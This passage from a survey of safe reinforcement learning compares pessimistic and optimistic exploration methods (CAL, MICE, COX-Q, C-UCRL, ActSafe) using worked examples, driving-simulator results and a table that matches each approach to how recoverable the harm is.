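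CAL was also tested on a real advertising platform, where the policy bid on behalf of 47,244 advertisers and could be updated only once a week. The constraint was each advertiser's target return on investment. In the last two of the four weeks, CAL violated 18.2% and 17.3% of these targets, compared with at least 20.9% and 19.5% for the other methods, and brought in more than twice as much in payments. A violation rate of about one in six would still be acceptable only where the harm is purely financial.

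MICE, the method from *Controlling Underestimation Bias* that stores unsafe states, adds an extra cost to any state that resembles those in which the previous policy incurred a cost:

extra cost = √(sum of 0.001 / (distance² + 0.001) over the ten nearest stored states)

Before rescaling, a state identical to all ten receives 3.2, one at a distance of 0.1 from each receives 0.95, and one at a distance of 1 from each receives 0.1. MICE multiplies this value by a factor that rises when the critic underestimates the costs of recent episodes and falls when it overestimates them. The factor also shrinks with every update so that the critic can converge to the true cost. As printed, the formula leaves less than 1% of the factor after 500 updates at γ = 0.99.

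The paper reports no violations during training on four running tasks with a speed limit. A further experiment supports placing the pessimism near known hazards. Replacing the extra cost with a constant lowered returns, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3.

The memory holds only hazards that the agent has encountered. In Passage D, it is empty after 100 crossings without an accident. After an accident, it keeps the state only until data from the next policy replaces that state. For driving, the paper suggests filling the memory from existing records of unsafe situations. That would also help with rare hazards, because other vehicles may have encountered hazards that this one has not.

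### Optimism with a limit

Li and colleagues designed COX-Q to keep ORAC's preference for uncertain actions while limiting the harm that exploration can add. It has five cost critics and five reward critics, all predicting quantiles, and it can leave the lowest costs out of its pooled training targets. Leaving out the lowest fifth raises the mean cost from 3.8 to 4.25 for both Passage A and Passage B. It changes nothing if every critic predicts a cost of 2 every day, as for Passage D after 100 quiet crossings.

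To explore, COX-Q shifts the policy's average action in a chosen direction. If the predicted mean cost is within the limit, the direction is the one in which the optimistic estimate of reward rises fastest. (The published pseudocode also subtracts a cost term here, unlike the text.) If the predicted cost is above the limit, the natural choice would be

g_r − λg_c,

where g_r and g_c are the directions in which the optimistic estimates of reward and cost rise fastest. This sum can still point towards higher cost when reward dominates it. COX-Q therefore uses the closest direction in which reward does not fall and cost does not rise.

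Suppose a car can accelerate or steer away from a hazard, and each pair of numbers lists acceleration first and steering second. Let g_r be (2, 0), because only acceleration brings reward, and let g_c be (1, −1), because acceleration adds danger and steering away reduces it. With λ = 0.5, the simple sum is (1.5, 0.5). Moving in that direction raises the cost, since 1.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1. If the policy varies equally in both actions, COX-Q changes the direction to (1, 1). The car accelerates less and steers more, so reward still rises and cost stays level. If the two estimates rise in exactly the same direction, no change can raise reward without raising cost, and COX-Q adds nothing to the policy's ordinary randomness.

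The predicted mean cost then limits the length of the step. If the mean is 3.8 and the limit is 5, the predicted cost can rise by 1.2. If it rises by 2 for each unit of movement, the step can be at most 0.6 units. If the mean is already above the limit and would rise further, the step is zero. The calculation assumes that the predicted cost changes linearly over the step. It uses only the critics' average prediction, so it doesn't account for the tail in Passage A or the disagreement about Passage B.

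A slower adjustment corrects for some of this by reducing the maximum step when the average cost of recent experience exceeds the limit, so it responds to actual as well as predicted harm.

### The driving test

Li and colleagues tested COX-Q in a traffic simulator with three scenarios: overtaking on a two-lane highway, turning left at an intersection without traffic lights, and turning left at a T-junction without traffic lights. Colliding, leaving the road or driving on the wrong side incurred a cost of 10, and the cost limit was 0.01. To compare the exploration methods, they gave the ORAC-style explorer the same type of quantile critic as COX-Q. They trained each policy for 512,000 steps and then tested it for 2,000 episodes.

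| | COX-Q | ORAC-style | CAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe training events, overtaking | 1,665 | 3,215 | 1,544 |
| Unsafe training events, intersection | 1,123 | 3,589 | 739 |
| Unsafe training events, T-junction | 1,794 | 3,837 | 1,675 |
| Test collisions, overtaking | 99 | 97 | 186 |
| Test collisions, intersection | 12 | 18 | 23 |
| Test collisions, T-junction | 21 | 28 | 36 |
| Test timeouts, overtaking | 0 | 887 | 1 |
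| Test timeouts, intersection | 0 | 12 | 1 |
| Test timeouts, T-junction | 5 | 86 | 17 |

COX-Q had 48% to 69% fewer unsafe training events than the ORAC-style explorer. But Li and colleagues trained each method only once per scenario, so the table doesn't show how much the results would vary with a different random seed. The differences in test collisions between the two explorers are small enough to be due to chance, even for these particular policies.

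The ORAC-style policy failed to reach its goal within 60 seconds in 887 of the overtaking tests (44%). That is far too many to be luck in the test episodes, although the training run itself may have been an unlucky one. The policy had 97 collisions in the other 1,113 episodes (8.7%), compared with a rate of 5.0% for COX-Q over all its episodes. The ORAC-style explorer had more accidents in training and was also too cautious afterwards. Those accidents may have made it too cautious by leading the critics to predict high costs for overtaking in general, but the experiment doesn't test this.

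The test covers only part of the method. Li and colleagues did not drop any cost quantiles, and they switched off the slower adjustment of the maximum step because, with a limit so close to zero, it would have ended exploration. The low limit also simplifies the bound on each step. Predicted cost is above 0.01 nearly everywhere, so COX-Q takes a full step when the predicted mean cost falls in the chosen direction and no step when it rises.

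CAL, which has no optimistic exploration, had fewer unsafe training events than COX-Q in all three scenarios, with the largest gap at the intersection. However, it had more collisions in testing. COX-Q's extra unsafe events in training may have helped it learn a safer final policy, but the two methods also use different critics, which could explain the difference. A driving run with COX-Q's critics and no optimistic exploration would separate the two explanations, but Li and colleagues did not report one.

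The experiments on running tasks with a speed limit did include that comparison, with ten runs per method. Both kinds of optimistic exploration raised the safety cost during training, but COX-Q kept it within the cost limit. The critics receive a cost signal whenever the robot runs too fast, so they can soon learn where exploration should be limited.

The choice of exploration strategy made little difference in the navigation tasks. Reward and cost conflicted in fewer than 10% of the first 200,000 steps, so COX-Q rarely had a conflict to resolve. While the critics were still underestimating the sparse costs, the agents exceeded the limit in both training and testing. Li and colleagues conclude that underestimated cost, more than exploration, is the main bottleneck in such tasks. They suggest training more often on informative past steps, which can help the critics learn from rare harm, but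 only if the agent has already encountered it.

### The case for pessimism

COX-Q's limit depends on critics that already predict the danger, and MICE can raise a prediction only after an accident. These corrections come too late if the first accident can destroy the robot or kill someone. When such harm is possible, an agent should treat an untried action as dangerous until it has evidence that the action is safe.

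Zheng and Ratliff (2020), in *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, turn this attitude into an algorithm with a guarantee, C-UCRL. For each action in each state, it adds a margin to the average observed cost and another to the average observed reward. It then finds the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the limit. For one state with two passages and one kind of cost, the upper bound is

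average cost + R √(ln(4π²t³/3δ) / 2N),

up to a maximum of R, the highest possible cost. Here t is the number of crossings so far, N is the number for this passage, and δ is the chance of failure that the designer accepts.

The margin depends on the number of visits, so it remains even when the critics agree for the wrong reason. Suppose the agent has crossed each of two passages 100 times, costs can reach 500, and δ is 5%. If one of the passages is D and every crossing cost 2, C-UCRL gives it an upper bound of about 166, compared with the ensemble's bound of 2. This protection works only if the designer knows that a cost of 500 is possible.

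It is also slow. If no cost can exceed 20, a passage that costs 2 every day needs about 600 crossings before its upper bound falls below 5, assuming the agent crosses the other passage equally often. If costs can reach 500, it needs about 665,000.

C-UCRL can still try an action before then, because its limit applies to a policy's long-run average cost. Suppose the agent knows a detour that always costs 2, and Passage B may cost up to 20. If the agent crosses B one day in six and takes the detour on the others, its average cost is at most 5, so it can start exploring B immediately. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy C-UCRL uses has a long-run average cost within the limit, although a single crossing may cost 20.

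The guarantee assumes that the agent already knows the transition probabilities and has to learn only the rewards and costs. Zheng and Ratliff give the example of a Mars rover that understands its own movements but not which places are hazardous. The guarantee also requires a baseline policy that meets the limit and, over time, takes every action in every state. No such policy exists if there is an action the agent must never take.

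The reward C-UCRL loses through learning also provably grows more slowly than the number of steps. The loss per step is roughly inversely proportional to the fourth root of that number, so halving it takes about 16 times as many steps. (The printed condition for this result has its inequality reversed, which makes the baseline periods short when the proof requires them to be long.) In a test with two actions, always using the higher-reward action would have broken the constraint, and the best policy used it 75% of the time. C-UCRL's average use of that action never exceeded 75%.

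### Enlarging a safe set

Counting visits separately for every action is infeasible for a robot with continuous actions. Safe-set methods need less data because they assume that similar behaviour has similar consequences. They start with policies already known to be safe, explore only among these, and add others as uncertainty falls.

Suppose a car has an upper cost bound of 3 at 2 metres per second, and the designer knows that cost rises by at most 1 for each additional metre per second. If the cost limit is 5, the car may drive at up to 4 metres per second. If data collected at that speed then lowers the upper bound there to 3.5, the car may drive at up to 5.5 metres per second. RACER's adaptive speed limit works in a similar way, but it uses learned critics instead of a known bound on how fast cost can rise.

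*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) develops a version for agents that learn a model of how the world responds to their actions. In the paper's theoretical analysis, the model is a Gaussian process, whose predictions become more uncertain with distance from the data. ActSafe decides whether a policy is safe by using the model that gives it the highest cost among all those consistent with the data. It then runs the safe policy expected to visit the most uncertain situations. After enough exploration, it switches to maximising reward.

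With a probability chosen in advance, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. The proof requires:

- at least one policy that is safe from the start;
- dynamics and costs that change smoothly, with known bounds on how fast;
- random disturbances that follow a bell curve of known size;
- a known cost for every state and action, so that only the dynamics remain to be learned.

The guarantee covers only small disturbances around a smooth prediction, so it does not cover Passage D, where a guard appears one day in a hundred. The method also cannot reach a safe policy that is surrounded by unsafe ones, however good that policy is, because the set never grows to include it.

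The set in the theorem can also grow extremely slowly. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps, each step has a cost of at most 1, the disturbance has size 0.1, and the next state moves by at most one unit per unit of change in the action. If a policy's pessimistic cost is 1 below the limit, the formula lets the next policy change each action by only about 0.00001. As and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical algorithm is difficult to implement in continuous spaces. Their implementation checks whether the highest predicted cost across the plausible models is within the limit, without requiring each new policy to be close to an old one. This remains safe as long as the true dynamics are among those models.

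On two small control tasks with Gaussian processes, ActSafe incurred no safety cost during ten episodes of exploration. An explorer without safety constraints and a version of ActSafe that used only the average model both incurred safety costs, but both later earned more reward than ActSafe.

For robots that learn from camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks. Untrained networks can't predict which policies are safe, so the agent first collected data for 200,000 steps, less than 5% of the total, with no safety requirement. After this warm-up, ActSafe had far fewer violations than the other methods over ten runs, and slightly less reward than the strongest one, LAMBDA. Where rewards were sparse, it earned much more than an agent that pursued reward directly. The guarantee doesn't hold for this version, because the networks can all fail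 to predict the same danger. A designer who can't tolerate accidents would also have to run the warm-up in a simulator or under close supervision.

### Matching the attitude to the danger

Whether an agent should be optimistic depends on what happens after a bad outcome. Suppose crossing Passage B would save 1 unit a day compared with a safe detour, over 20 days. The critics' votes imply a 10% chance of a bad crossing, so the expected saving is 18, which justifies a trial if a bad first crossing would lose less than 180. If the true chance is 30%, the break-even loss falls to about 47. The decision therefore depends heavily on a probability that nobody has measured, and an error in that probability matters more as the harm grows.

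The other considerations are whether the agent can test an action on a small scale and whether it has a safe policy to start from.

| Can the agent recover from the harm? | Are small tests possible? | Is a safe policy available? | Suitable approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, cheaply | Not needed | Not needed | Optimism, as in ORAC |
| Yes, at some expense | Yes | Helpful | Limited optimism, as in COX-Q, once the critics have learned from some real costs |
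| No | Yes | Yes | Pessimism with a growing safe set, as in ActSafe |
| No | No | Yes | Keep to the safe policy and study the action in simulation or existing records |
| No | Either | No | Do not train in the real environment until a safe policy exists |

The agent cannot test Passage B on a small scale, because it cannot cross only part of it. Crossing on only one day in six reduces the average harm but not the harm on that day. A safe policy can come from a simulator or human demonstrations, and a recovery policy like SEVI's is a partial substitute.

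The same machine may need different approaches for different actions. A delivery robot can be optimistic about how sharply it can turn at walking pace in an empty yard, where a mistake would cause only a scratch. If the yard ends at a staircase, the robot should approach the edge only as far as its evidence indicates is safe.
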